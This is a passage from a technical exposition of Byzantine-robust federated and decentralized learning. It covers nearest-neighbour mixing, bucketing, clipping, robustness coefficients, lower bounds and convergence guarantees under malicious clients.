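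The second counterexample puts each attacker in a different group. With 17 clients, 4 attackers and groups of two, four of the nine groups may contain an attacker, so the attackers' share grows from 24% of clients to 44% of groups. With groups of three, they could control four of the six groups, a majority. To rule this out, the group size s can be at most n/(2f). Once attackers exceed a quarter of the clients, the largest safe group size is one, and bucketing only shuffles the updates. NNM averages n − f updates, which is more than half of them for any f below n/2.

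The five-client example shows the difference, and also that it does not always favour NNM. With groups of two, there are 15 equally likely ways to form two pairs and leave one client on its own. The median of the three averages then depends on the draw:

| | b = 7.9 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucketing, then median: range of outputs | 2 to 5.95 | 2 to 7 |
| Bucketing, then median: average squared error | 1.85 | 4.90 |
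| Mixing, then median: squared error | 3.90 | 0 |
| Median alone: squared error | 1 | 1 |

NNM removes the error under the extreme attack, while bucketing increases it. Under the moderate attack, bucketing has less than half the average squared error of NNM, but the median does best without either. Five numbers are too few to rank the methods, but the example shows that whether pre-averaging helps or hurts depends on how the honest updates are spread.

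Allouah and colleagues compared NNM with bucketing while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, two of them Byzantine, and a Dirichlet α of 1. At every step they measured the error as the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean, divided by the standard deviation of the honest updates. They used two attacks: A Little Is Enough (ALIE), whose vectors stay within the normal spread of honest updates, and Fall of Empires, which sends a scaled and reversed honest mean. Under both, the error was consistently lower with NNM than with bucketing, and it fluctuated less. C4DT's *ByzFL*, a Python library for simulating federated learning under attack, includes both methods.

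### From a network without a server

Averaging nearest neighbours came from networks in which clients exchange models directly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) called it nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA) in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*. In each round of their algorithm, MoNNA, an honest node updates its own model with a momentum step and sends the result to the others. It then waits for only n − f − 1 models to arrive, because one silent attacker could stall it forever if it waited for all of them. With its own model, it now has n − f. It discards the f farthest from its own and averages the remaining n − 2f.

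This needs no median afterwards, because an honest node can measure every distance from its own model, which is honest. A server has no reliable vector to measure from, as Allouah and colleagues pointed out, so NNM treats every received update as the centre in turn. At least n − f of those centres are honest, but the server cannot identify them, so it needs the median to combine the results safely.

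Without a server, each honest node keeps its own average, and the nodes can drift apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore tracked how much of the honest nodes' spread remains after an exchange and how far their average has moved. Both quantities also help explain NNM. In the five-client example with b = 7.9, the honest clients' mixed updates are 3, 3, 4.975 and 4.975. Mixing reduces their variance from 7.5 to 0.98 but moves their mean from 3 to 3.99. The proof of NNM's guarantee bounds the remaining variance plus the squared shift in the mean, and in this example their sum is 1.95.

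The serverless setting is harder, so the guarantees are weaker. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that MoNNA tolerates up to n/11 faulty nodes with one exchange per round, and close to n/5 if the number of exchanges grows with the logarithm of n. NNM with a server works for any f below n/2. An earlier serverless method, from *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), tolerated just under n/3 faulty nodes with a trimmed mean, but required many more gradient computations.

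On CIFAR-10, with 3 of 16 nodes faulty and fairly evenly distributed data (α = 5), MoNNA nearly matched the accuracy of fault-free training under four attacks. The experiment was deliberately made harder by having the faulty nodes' messages always arrive first. The closest rival, self-centred clipping, fell to 10% accuracy under two of the attacks, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

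Clipping is the main alternative to discarding distant models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) describes a rule in which each node measures differences from its own model, as in NNA, but shortens any difference longer than a threshold τ to length τ. With a fixed threshold, a model that moves just beyond it still counts almost as before, so clipping avoids the sudden jumps of NNA. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) treats NNA as a form of trimming, which sets long differences to zero, and finds that its theoretical robustness conditions match those of clipping up to a factor of 4. That analysis also covers networks in which nodes can reach only some of the others, whereas the original NNA analysis assumed that every node could reach every other node.

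Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, used this connection to look for better mixing steps. They describe NNM as a server simulating one round of NNA on behalf of all its clients. Each mixed update can be written as

yᵢ = xᵢ − (1/(n − f)) · Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where the sum includes only the n − f shortest differences. Other robust ways of adding up the differences give other mixing steps, and each has a factor δ, such that a rule with robustness coefficient κ has a coefficient of at most δ(1 + κ) after mixing. For NNM, δ is 8f/(n − f). The best alternative that Gaucher and colleagues list has a δ of 4f/(n − f), which halves the bound for the same median and the same number of attackers.

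## Why mixing followed by the median has a smaller worst-case error

The coordinate-wise median alone can be wrong by about one honest standard deviation even if only one client in a thousand is Byzantine. If the server mixes first, the largest possible error shrinks along with the attackers' share of the clients. Allouah and colleagues proved that if an aggregation rule is (f, κ)-robust, then mixing followed by that rule is (f, κ′)-robust with

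κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

for any f below n/2 and any number of parameters. With 1,001 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the first factor is about 0.08. The median's exact coefficient κ* is 1.02 in that case, so κ′ is at most 0.16.

The proof has three steps. S is the set of n − f honest updates, with mean x̄_S and variance V. The argument must hold for every possible S.

### Step 1: each mixed update is an average over nearly the right set

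Each update xᵢ has a set of n − f nearest neighbours. Only f updates lie outside S, so at most f of these neighbours do. The neighbour set is the same size as S, so it omits one honest update for each update it includes from outside S. With 17 clients and four attackers, both sets have 13 members, and at most four members of either set are missing from the other.

The mixed update yᵢ is the average of the neighbour set. When we subtract x̄_S from it, every update that belongs to both sets cancels, which leaves

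yᵢ − x̄_S = (1/(n − f)) · [Σ over outsiders (xⱼ − xᵢ) − Σ over omitted (xⱼ − xᵢ)]

Subtracting xᵢ from every term does not change the difference between the two sums, because they have equally many terms. There are at most 2f terms in all, and the squared length of a sum of 2f vectors is at most 2f times the sum of their squared lengths.

An outsider could only enter the neighbour set by being at least as close to xᵢ as the honest updates that it displaced. The outsiders' squared distances from xᵢ therefore add up to no more than those of the omitted honest updates, which in turn add up to no more than those of all honest updates. So

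‖yᵢ − x̄_S‖² ≤ (4f/(n − f)) · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²

with the sum running over S. The attackers' vectors no longer appear on the right-hand side. However far away an attacker goes, the bound depends only on how far the honest updates are from xᵢ.

### Step 2: the honest clients' mixed updates are close to the honest mean on average

For an honest client far from all the others, the bound in step 1 is large. It becomes useful after averaging over all honest clients i. The average squared distance between two members of S, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is exactly 2V. Averaging the inequality therefore gives

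(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖yᵢ − x̄_S‖² ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · V

The left side is the sum of V′, the variance of the honest clients' mixed updates around their own mean ȳ_S, and B², where B is the distance from ȳ_S to the original honest mean x̄_S. So V′ + B² is at most 8f/(n − f) times V.

The bound can be much larger than the sum. In the earlier example, with honest values 0, 1, 4 and 7 and an attacker at 7.9, the sum is 1.95 and the bound is 15.

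### Step 3: the aggregation rule adds its own error

The server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule to the mixed updates. By the definition of κ, the output is within √(κV′) of ȳ_S. The distance from ȳ_S to x̄_S is B, so the total error is at most √κ·√V′ + B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most (κ + 1)(V′ + B²). Substituting the result of step 2 completes the proof.

The 1 in κ + 1 comes from the shift B. Mixing has already moved the honest clients' average, so even a later rule that recovered ȳ_S exactly would leave this part of the error.

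For the median, Allouah and colleagues' coefficient κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² gives

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (1 + 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))²)

The exact κ* for an odd number of clients, (n − 1)/(n + 1 − 2f), gives a smaller and simpler bound, because κ* + 1 equals 2(n − f)/(n + 1 − 2f) and the factor n − f cancels:

κ′ ≤ 16f/(n + 1 − 2f)

The proof also holds if the server overestimates the number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a version for any assumed number f̂ between f and n/2, with 12f̂/(n − f) replacing 8f/(n − f).

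### The two clusters again

The −1/+1 example shows the mechanism for any number of attackers. Suppose the n − f honest clients split evenly between −1 and +1, so their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. If all f attackers send +1, the median alone returns 1.

A client at −1 has (n − f)/2 updates at distance zero, and values of +1 fill the other half of its neighbour set, so its mixed update is 0. A client at +1 has (n − f)/2 + f updates at distance zero. If n is at least 3f, all of these fit into its neighbour set and values of −1 fill the remaining places, so its mixed update is 2f/(n − f). Clients at +1 are the majority, so the median of the mixed updates is also 2f/(n − f).

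With 17 clients, mixing lowers the output from 1 to 0.125 when there is one attacker, to 0.43 when there are three, and to 0.83 when there are five. With seven attackers, 12 updates are at +1 and each neighbour set holds only 10, so clients at +1 average only +1 values and mixing no longer helps.

### A floor that no rule can beat

Allouah and colleagues also proved that no (f, κ)-robust rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose the server receives n − f zeros and f ones. There are at least two possible explanations:

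- The zeros are the honest updates, and the attackers sent the ones. The honest variance is 0, so the definition requires the rule to return exactly 0.
- The ones are honest, along with n − 2f of the zeros. The attackers sent the other f zeros. The honest mean is f/(n − f) and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

The server cannot distinguish these cases, so it returns 0 in both. In the second case its squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing this by the variance gives f/(n − 2f). With four attackers among 17 clients, this lower bound is 4/9.

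The f honest clients who sent 1 have no influence on the result. They may be the only ones with data on a rare disease or, in the earlier keyboard example, the only ones who write in Welsh. A rule that ignores f attackers whenever everyone else agrees must also ignore f honest clients in the same position. Mixing cannot protect them, because the same lower bound on error applies to it.

Part of this floor comes from the requirement that the error be zero whenever honest clients agree. Without this requirement, a server could output f/(2(n − f)), halfway between the two possible means, which would halve its error in the second case but make it wrong in the first. This is why the five-client example in the first section gave a minimum error of G/√2, whereas the floor on κ implies an error of √2·G for the same numbers.

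### What "optimal in order" means

When few of the clients are attackers, the floor is roughly f/n. The median's κ stays near 1 as the share of attackers shrinks, so the ratio of κ to the floor grows without limit. The combination's κ′ shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the floor does. Allouah and colleagues call this optimal, meaning κ′ is within a constant factor of the floor.

That factor can be large. With their coefficient for the median, κ′ is about 40 times the floor when attackers are rare, and the ratio grows without limit as f approaches n/2. They therefore assume that n ≥ (2 + ν)f for some fixed ν > 0. With the exact κ*, the ratio is below 16 for every odd n and every f from 1 to (n − 1)/2, so the assumption is unnecessary.

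An order-optimal method also doesn't necessarily improve the bound for a particular n and f. With 17 clients, adding mixing to the median lowers Allouah and colleagues' bound from about 4.6 to 2.8 when there is one attacker, but raises it from about 5.3 to 6.7 with two and from about 8.3 to 23 with four. For large n, mixing lowers the bound only when fewer than about 9.4% of clients are Byzantine. A comparison with the exact κ* is stricter, since the bound 16f/(n + 1 − 2f) is below κ* only when f is less than (n − 1)/16, or about 6% of clients.

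The order of the lower bound also depends on whether the definition squares the distances. Bolatov and colleagues use unsquared distances. In the second explanation above, the error is f/(n − f) and the average distance of the honest updates from their mean is 2f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so no rule can have a coefficient below (n − f)/(2(n − 2f)). This bound is more than 1/2 however few attackers there are. The median's coefficient of 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) is exactly four times the bound, so the median alone already has the optimal order, and mixing could improve only the constant.

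The squared and unsquared floors come from the same set of updates. When a few honest clients are far from a group that agrees, the standard deviation is much larger than the average distance, so the same error is a much smaller multiple of the standard deviation than of the average distance.

### With many attackers, mixing makes the worst case worse

A small change to the floor example shows that the combination's worst case becomes worse than the median's, so the high upper bound is not just the result of a loose proof.

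Suppose n − 2f honest clients send 0, the other f honest clients send 1, and the f attackers send −0.99. The neighbour set of each update at 0 contains all the zeros and the f next-closest updates. Those are the attackers' updates, because −0.99 is slightly closer to 0 than 1 is, so the set excludes every honest update at 1. The attackers' updates have the same neighbour set, so n − f of the mixed updates equal −0.99f/(n − f).

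Every robust rule has to return that value, because n − f of its inputs agree. The honest mean is on the other side of zero, at f/(n − f). As the attackers move closer to −1, the error approaches 2f/(n − f), twice the error in the floor example. So κ′ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) whatever robust rule follows NNM.

With four attackers among 17 clients, the honest mean is 0.31 and the combination returns −0.30. The median alone would have returned 0. For an odd number of clients, this gives exact limits on where mixing helps in the worst case:

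- If f is below (n − 1)/16, mixing lowers the median's worst-case κ.
- If f is (n − 1)/4 or more, mixing raises it.
- In between, the two bounds leave the question open.

The table gives the values for 17 clients.

| Byzantine clients f | Floor for any rule | Median alone, exact κ* | Mixing, then median: κ′ is at least | Mixing, then median: κ′ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
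| 2 | 0.15 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.60 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.67 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 32 | 64 |

A value of 1 corresponds to an average squared error equal to the honest variance. The server would get this error if it knew which clients were honest and picked one of their updates at random. With four attackers, the combination can have a larger error than that.

In the last row, where attackers make up just under half of the clients, the worst-case κ of the median without mixing equals the floor, so no rule has a smaller one. Mixing at least quadruples this κ.

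The combination does much better in a large federation with few attackers. With 1,001 clients and 10 attackers, its κ′ is between 0.04 and 0.16, compared with 1.02 for the median alone.

### What the worst case does not explain

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean has the optimal order without mixing. Its coefficient, which *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) also uses, is (6f/(n − 2f))·(1 + f/(n − 2f)). For 17 clients with one, two and four attackers, this is about 0.43, 1.1 and 3.9. Putting these values into the composition theorem gives 0.71, 2.2 and 12, so mixing makes the bound worse, as it does for every n and every f from 1 up to n/2.

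Yet mixing considerably improved the trimmed mean's accuracy in Allouah and colleagues' experiments. Their theorem therefore cannot fully explain why mixing works, even for the median. They suggest that an average-case analysis might capture the improvement.

The examples so far suggest that such an analysis would have to account for how honest updates differ from one another. The attack at −0.99 does so much damage because nearly all honest clients agree and the remaining f all differ from them in the same direction. Honest updates in a large model may look quite different. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest values varied independently, and one attacker among 17 clients caused a squared error of about 0.3% of the variance. This is below the worst-case floor of 6.7% for one attacker because the floor applies to the least favourable set of updates.

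Mixing also removes exaggerated attacks completely in cases where the trimmed mean does not, as in the five-client example with an attacker at 100. A worst-case coefficient does not reflect this, because it depends only on the most damaging attack.

An average-case theorem would need assumptions about how honest updates are distributed. The (f, κ)-robustness definition is designed to avoid such assumptions, which are hard to justify when clients' data differ in unknown ways. An average-case theorem would give more realistic predictions, but its guarantee would likely cover fewer situations.

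### A tighter way to mix

When an attacker displaces an honest update, nearest-neighbour mixing loses accuracy both because the attacker's value enters the average and because the honest value leaves it. Mixing with clipping avoids part of this loss by keeping every update but limiting how far each one can shift the average.

For each client i, the server computes the differences xᵢ − xⱼ and sorts them by length. It takes the length of the 2f-th longest as a threshold τ and shortens every longer difference to τ, without changing its direction. The mixed update is then

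yᵢ = xᵢ − (1/(n − f)) · Σ (clipped differences)

with the sum running over all n clients. The threshold adapts to the updates, so the server does not need to know the honest variance.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, developed this clipped sum for networks without a server. They measure the accuracy of such sums with a constant ρ, which is the coefficient of f/(n − f) in the notation of step 1. Trimming, as in NNM, has ρ = 4, and the clipped sum has ρ = 2.

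At least f of the 2f longest differences belong to honest clients. Clipping removes the excess over τ from each of these, so the error it causes is their total length minus at least fτ. The f attackers add at most τ each, or fτ in total. The error in the sum is therefore at most the total length of the clipped honest differences, of which there are at most 2f. Squaring this bound gives a factor of 2f/(n − f), which improves on the 4f/(n − f) in step 1.

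Steps 2 and 3 stay the same. In their 2026 paper, Gaucher and colleagues used this to turn any such sum into a mixing step for a server, with

κ′ ≤ (2ρf/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

The clipped sum thus has the factor 4f/(n − f), half of NNM's. Combined with the exact κ* of the median, this gives κ′ ≤ 8f/(n + 1 − 2f) for an odd number of clients. This bound is lower than the median's κ* when f < (n − 1)/8, which is twice the threshold for NNM's bound.

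In the example with attackers at −0.99, clipping makes the honest clients at 1 and the attackers pull the clients at 0 equally in opposite directions, so the clients at 0 stay there. If f is below n/3, these clients outnumber all the others combined or the remaining mixed updates also lie close to 0, and the error falls to about half of that with NNM.

The five-client example also shows a drawback. The table gives the squared error for honest values of 0, 1, 4 and 7 under three possible attacks.

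| Attacker sends | Median alone | NNM, then median | Clipped mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.9 | 4.00 | 8.85 | 2.25 |
| 7.9 | 1.00 | 3.90 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.25 |

Clipping has a much smaller error against the two attacks that stay close to the honest values. Against the extreme attack, NNM has no error because it drops the attacker, while clipping still lets the attacker shift the result by the maximum amount allowed. A method with a smaller worst-case coefficient can therefore have a larger error under an extreme attack.

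Better sums of this kind can bring little further improvement. Gaucher and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that no rule can have ρ below 1. They found a clipping threshold that achieves ρ = 1, but computing it requires knowing which clients are honest. It is still unknown whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1.

Gaucher and colleagues also found that the server does not need mixing. It starts from any estimate of the honest mean, clips the differences between the estimate and all n updates in the same way, moves the estimate by their sum divided by n − f, and repeats. After each repetition, the squared error is at most 2f/(n − f) times the sum of the previous squared error and the variance V. If f is below n/3, this bound settles at a level that corresponds to κ = 2f/(n − 3f). The result is a version of the Huber estimator from robust statistics, which treats small deviations as an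 average does and large ones as a median does.

With one attacker among 17 clients, this rule's κ is 0.14, about twice the floor, whereas NNM followed by the median can have a κ′ of at least 0.27. With four attackers, the rule's κ is 1.6, the same as for the median alone, and with six or more there is no guarantee. Gaucher and colleagues know of no rule with a tighter proved coefficient. They note that this rule's κ is below 1 when fewer than a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, and put the corresponding limit for the trimmed mean at about one in 25. The trimmed mean's limit is higher than that, about one in nine, according to Allouah and colleagues' formula for its coefficient.

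## What the guarantee means for a whole training run

The coefficient κ limits the server's error in one round, but a training run has hundreds or thousands of rounds, and errors in earlier rounds shift the model that later rounds start from. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, training still reaches models at which the honest loss, meaning the average loss of the honest clients, has a small gradient. The size of this gradient depends on κ and G².

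### Why the theory aims for a small gradient

A stationary point is a model at which the gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent stops there. The model with the lowest loss is a stationary point, but there can be others. Suppose a model with two parameters predicts θ₁θ₂ and the right answer is 1, so the loss is the squared error (1 − θ₁θ₂)². The gradient is zero at (0, 0), where the loss is 1, although the loss is 0 wherever θ₁θ₂ = 1. The loss falls in some directions from (0, 0) and rises in others, so (0, 0) is a saddle point.

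Finding the lowest loss of a neural network is computationally intractable in the worst case, even without attackers, so the guarantee is only for a model near a stationary point. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm (f, ε)-Byzantine resilient if, despite f Byzantine clients, it outputs a model at which the gradient of the honest loss has squared length at most ε.

The guarantee does not ensure high accuracy. The loss near a stationary point may be high, and even a model with low training loss can predict poorly on new data. The honest loss is an average, so it can be low even when the model performs badly for one unusual client.

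For some losses, a small gradient does imply a loss near its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires that, for some μ > 0, the squared gradient norm is always at least 2μ times the gap between the loss and its minimum. If μ = 0.5, a squared gradient norm of 0.01 puts the loss within 0.01 of its minimum. Least-squares regression satisfies this condition, but the loss of a neural network may not.

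### From one round to many

The theorem for full gradients assumes that the G² bound holds and that the honest loss is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. The server uses a learning rate of 1/L and any (f, κ)-robust rule. After T rounds, it outputs the model at which the aggregate R was shortest. Allouah and colleagues state that this model θ̂ satisfies

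‖∇ℒ(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T

where ℒ is the honest loss and Δ is the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value.

The proof compares the gradient ∇ℒ in each round with the server's error e = R − ∇ℒ.

1. Smoothness implies that the step changes the honest loss by at most (‖e‖² − ‖∇ℒ‖²)/(2L). The loss therefore falls whenever the error is shorter than the gradient.
2. By the definition of κ and the G² bound, ‖e‖² is at most κG².
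3. Rearranging gives ‖∇ℒ‖² ≤ κG² + 2L · (loss before the step − loss after it).
4. Over T rounds, the loss can fall by at most Δ in total. The average of ‖∇ℒ‖² over the run is therefore at most κG² + 2LΔ/T.

The published proof contains a mistake in its last step, which goes from this average to the model that the server outputs. That step treats the gradient at θ̂ as equal to the aggregate at θ̂, although the two differ by the error e. The constant 4 is too small.

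The earlier example with 17 clients and the median alone shows this. Eight honest clients have the gradient θ − 1 and eight have θ + 1, so the honest gradient is θ, and L, G² and κ are all 1. Training starts at θ = 2.9.

| Round | Model θ | Honest gradient | Attacker sends | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

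The model then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The shortest aggregate comes from round 1, so the server outputs the starting model, whose squared gradient is 8.41. The stated bound, 4 + 16.8/T, is below 8.41 from the fourth round on.

If we count the error both when the server compares aggregates and when it relies on the one it selects, we get a correct bound of 9κG² + 6LΔ/T. This has the same order as the original bound, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds. The bound on the average in step 4 needs no correction. It also applies to the expected squared gradient of a model drawn at random from the run, and the figures below use it. In the example, the average approaches 1, which equals κG², so the first term of the bound on the average cannot be improved in general.

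### What more training removes

The term 2LΔ/T shrinks as training continues, while κG² stays the same. If L = 10, Δ = 2.3 and G² = 1 in the federation of 1,001 clients with 10 attackers, the first term is 0.46 after 100 rounds and 0.0046 after 10,000. The second is 1.02 for the median alone and at most 0.16 for mixing followed by the median. After about 280 rounds, the first term, which is the only one that more training can reduce, is smaller than 0.16.

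In general, substituting κ′ for κ gives the combination a bound of order (f/n)G² + 1/T. If all honest clients have the same gradients, G is zero and only the 1/T term remains.

The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. In the two-cluster example with one attacker among 17 clients, if the attacker always copies the same group, the model settles at a squared gradient of 1 with the median alone. Adding mixing reduces this to 1/64, and the model settles 1/8 from the optimum. The bound for this example is 1.0 because it also covers less favourable sets of updates.

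### An error that no algorithm can avoid

Part of this remaining error is inherent in the problem. Allouah and colleagues, adapting an argument by Karimireddy and colleagues, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

for all smooth losses that satisfy the G² bound. They extend the two-explanation argument behind the floor on κ to a whole training run. In their construction, n − f clients have the loss θ²/2 and the other f have (θ − z)²/2. If those f clients are Byzantine, the best model is 0. If f of the clients in the larger group are Byzantine instead, it is zf/(n − f). The server receives the same gradients in both cases throughout training, so it can do no better than the midpoint. Choosing z as large as the G² bound allows gives the formula.

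The attackers in this construction compute gradients correctly, but on data they choose. They behave consistently throughout training, so keeping a history of each client does not expose them.

For 10 attackers among 1,001 clients, the lower bound is 0.0025G². Mixing followed by the median guarantees at most 0.16G², and for odd n its guarantee is always less than 64 times the lower bound. The guarantee for the median alone is about 400 times the lower bound in this example, and that ratio grows without limit as the share of attackers falls.

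### Random batches and client momentum

*Fixing by Mixing* also covers clients that send momentum vectors built from small random batches, with the added assumption that the gradients of single examples within each client's dataset have a variance of at most σ². Allouah and colleagues proved that the expected squared gradient is then at most 36κG² plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. Halving these terms takes about four times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when clients send full gradients.

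Their proof first bounds how far apart the honest momentum vectors are. Their expected variance is at most

3 · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + 1/(n − f)) · σ² + 3G²

Momentum divides the noise term by 19 when β = 0.9, as in the first section, and by 199 when β = 0.99. The G² term does not contain β, because differences between clients' data persist from round to round.

A long memory also has a drawback. The running average includes gradients computed on older models, which become more misleading the further the model has moved since. The theorem therefore links the learning rate γ to β through 1 − β² = 24γL. For β = 0.9, γ is about 0.008/L, compared with 1/L for full gradients.

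Mixing also speeds up the removal of noise. The main shrinking term is proportional to

σ · √(6κ + 1/(n − f)) / √T

Without attackers, plain averaging has κ = 0, and the noise falls as more clients join. The median's κ stays near 1, so adding clients barely reduces the noise. In the federation of 1,001 clients, replacing the median's κ with the bound for nearest-neighbour mixing plus the median shrinks the noise term to any given size in about a sixth as many rounds.

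This guarantee holds only in expectation over the random batches and the server's random choice of output model from the run, so an individual run can do worse. The expectation implies that the squared gradient exceeds ten times the bound with a probability of at most 10%, but (f, ε)-Byzantine resilience must hold without exception. Bucketing adds random shuffles, which remain even when clients send full gradients. Allouah and colleagues left open whether their method converges almost surely (with probability 1).

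### When the spread of gradients has no limit

All of these results assume that one finite G² bounds the variance of the clients' gradients at every possible model. The least-squares example from the first section violates this, since the variance of its two gradients is θ²/4, which has no upper bound. But the square of their average is also θ²/4, so the clients disagree strongly only where the average gradient is large, and there the server can tolerate a larger error.

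The alternative assumption from the first section, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, allows for this by letting the variance reach G² + B²‖ḡ‖². The least-squares example satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues showed that when every honest client's loss is convex and smooth, and the honest loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the assumption holds with

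- G² equal to twice the mean squared gradient of the honest clients at the best model;
- B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client.

G² then measures only how much clients disagree at the best model. If one model is best for all of them, G is zero. But B² can be large. For example, it is 19 if L_max is ten times μ.

The convergence proof needs one change. The squared error in step 2 is now at most κG² + κB²‖∇ℒ‖², and moving the last term to the left-hand side gives an average squared gradient of at most

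(κG² + 2LΔ/T) / (1 − κB²)

provided that κB² is less than 1. If κB² is 0.5, both the permanent error and the number of rounds needed double. Allouah and colleagues saw slower training in experiments too, but they do not know whether every robust algorithm must slow down.

They also compared a version of this bound with measured losses on a least-squares task with 20 honest clients. The predicted and measured errors grew similarly as attackers were added, but once more than a quarter of clients were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss before training.

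### A lower breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved that a positive B lowers the breakdown point to 1/(2 + B²), which is 1/3 for B = 1 and 1/6 for B = 2. With 17 clients, no algorithm can give a guarantee against six attackers when B = 1, or against three when B = 2.

An example with three clients shows why. Their gradients are 0, θ and θ − z, and one of the last two clients is Byzantine. The client with gradient 0 has a constant loss, so the best model is either 0 or z, depending on which of the other two is honest. In both cases, the honest pair satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1 for any z. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, and z can be arbitrarily large, so no algorithm can bound the error. If the condition had only the G² term, it would limit z.

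A rule with the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would work up to this breakdown point. Mixing followed by the median has a larger κ′. The bound on κ′, 16f/(n + 1 − 2f), guarantees κ′B² < 1 only if f is below (n + 1)/(2 + 16B²). Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that rules with NNM achieve the optimal order of error but not the optimal breakdown point.

This is a real limitation of mixing and not only of the proof. Suppose 17 clients train a model with one parameter, and three of them are Byzantine:

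- 11 honest clients have the loss θ²/2 and send θ.
- 3 honest clients have the loss 3θ² and send 6θ.
- The 3 attackers send −11θ/3.

All honest clients agree that θ = 0 is best, and their gradients satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1. For a client that sends θ, the attackers' updates are closer than the three at 6θ, so its neighbour set contains the 11 updates at θ and the three from the attackers, which average to zero. The attackers have the same neighbour set, so 14 of the 17 mixed updates are zero, and every robust rule must return zero. The model therefore never moves, however far from the optimum it starts. The median without mixing would have returned θ and moved the model toward the optimum.

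The same construction works whenever f/n exceeds 1/(2 + 4B²), whatever robust rule follows NNM. For large n, this leaves the following limits on the share of Byzantine clients:

| B | No algorithm works from | Mixing, then median can stall above | Mixing, then median has a guarantee below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 17% | 5.6% | 1.5% |

With even one attacker, the median alone has no guarantee for B ≥ 1, because its κ* is then at least 1. Training can also stall. For example, if eight honest clients send 0, eight send θ, and one attacker sends 0, the median is 0 and the model stops updating. Mixing changes the output to 7θ/16, close to the honest mean of θ/2, so the model still approaches the optimum.

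In practice, B is hard to estimate, and a server that cannot inspect client data cannot easily tell which row of the table applies. An honest majority is not enough to rule out failure. When each client held examples of only one digit, Allouah and colleagues measured a collapse once more than a quarter of clients were Byzantine.

### Losses with steeper curvature

L-smoothness can also fail. The gradient of θ⁴ is 4θ³, which changes faster as θ moves away from zero, so no single L works everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step from θ = 10 leads to θ = −390, and the next step is far larger.

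Bolatov and colleagues use a weaker assumption called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, under which the gradient may change at a rate of up to L₀ plus L₁ times its own length. Their server divides the aggregated momentum by its length before taking a step, so every step has the same length, however steep the loss is. With bounded batch noise, they prove that the smallest expected gradient length over K rounds of training is at most a term of order K^(−1/4) plus 4κG. The K^(−1/4) rate matches that of the earlier momentum theorem, which bounds the squared length by a term of order 1/√T.

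The theorem does not show which round has the smallest expected gradient. It also requires the step length and momentum weight to depend on K, but the experiments use a fixed momentum weight and a step length that shrinks over time.

The κ in this result comes from the unsquared definition of robustness. As the previous section showed, no rule can have an unsquared coefficient below 1/2 without further assumptions, so mixing cannot make it shrink with f/n. Bolatov and colleagues therefore add a bounded-leverage condition: no honest update may be farther from the honest mean than C times the average distance. Mixing then gives

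κ′ = (8κ + 4) · C · f/(n − f)

The condition always holds with C = n − f, but the formula then gives κ′ = (8κ + 4)f, which is worse than no mixing. In the federation of 1,001 clients, the median's unsquared coefficient without the avoidable √d is about 2.0. Mixing lowers the bound to 0.4 if C = 2, but raises it if C is above about 10.

One unusual client can be enough to cross that threshold. If 990 honest updates are at distance 1 from the honest mean and the Welsh speaker's is at distance 100, C is about 91 and κ′ is about 18. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a few honest clients have very different data, which is a situation mixing was meant to handle.

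### Compressed updates

Updates to large models take a lot of bandwidth to send. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* analyses clients that send only a compressed correction in each round, for example the largest 10% of its entries. The server keeps a running copy of each client's vector and adds that client's corrections to it. Whatever compression leaves out remains in the difference between the client's vector and the server's copy, so the client can send it later. The server applies the robust rule to these copies.

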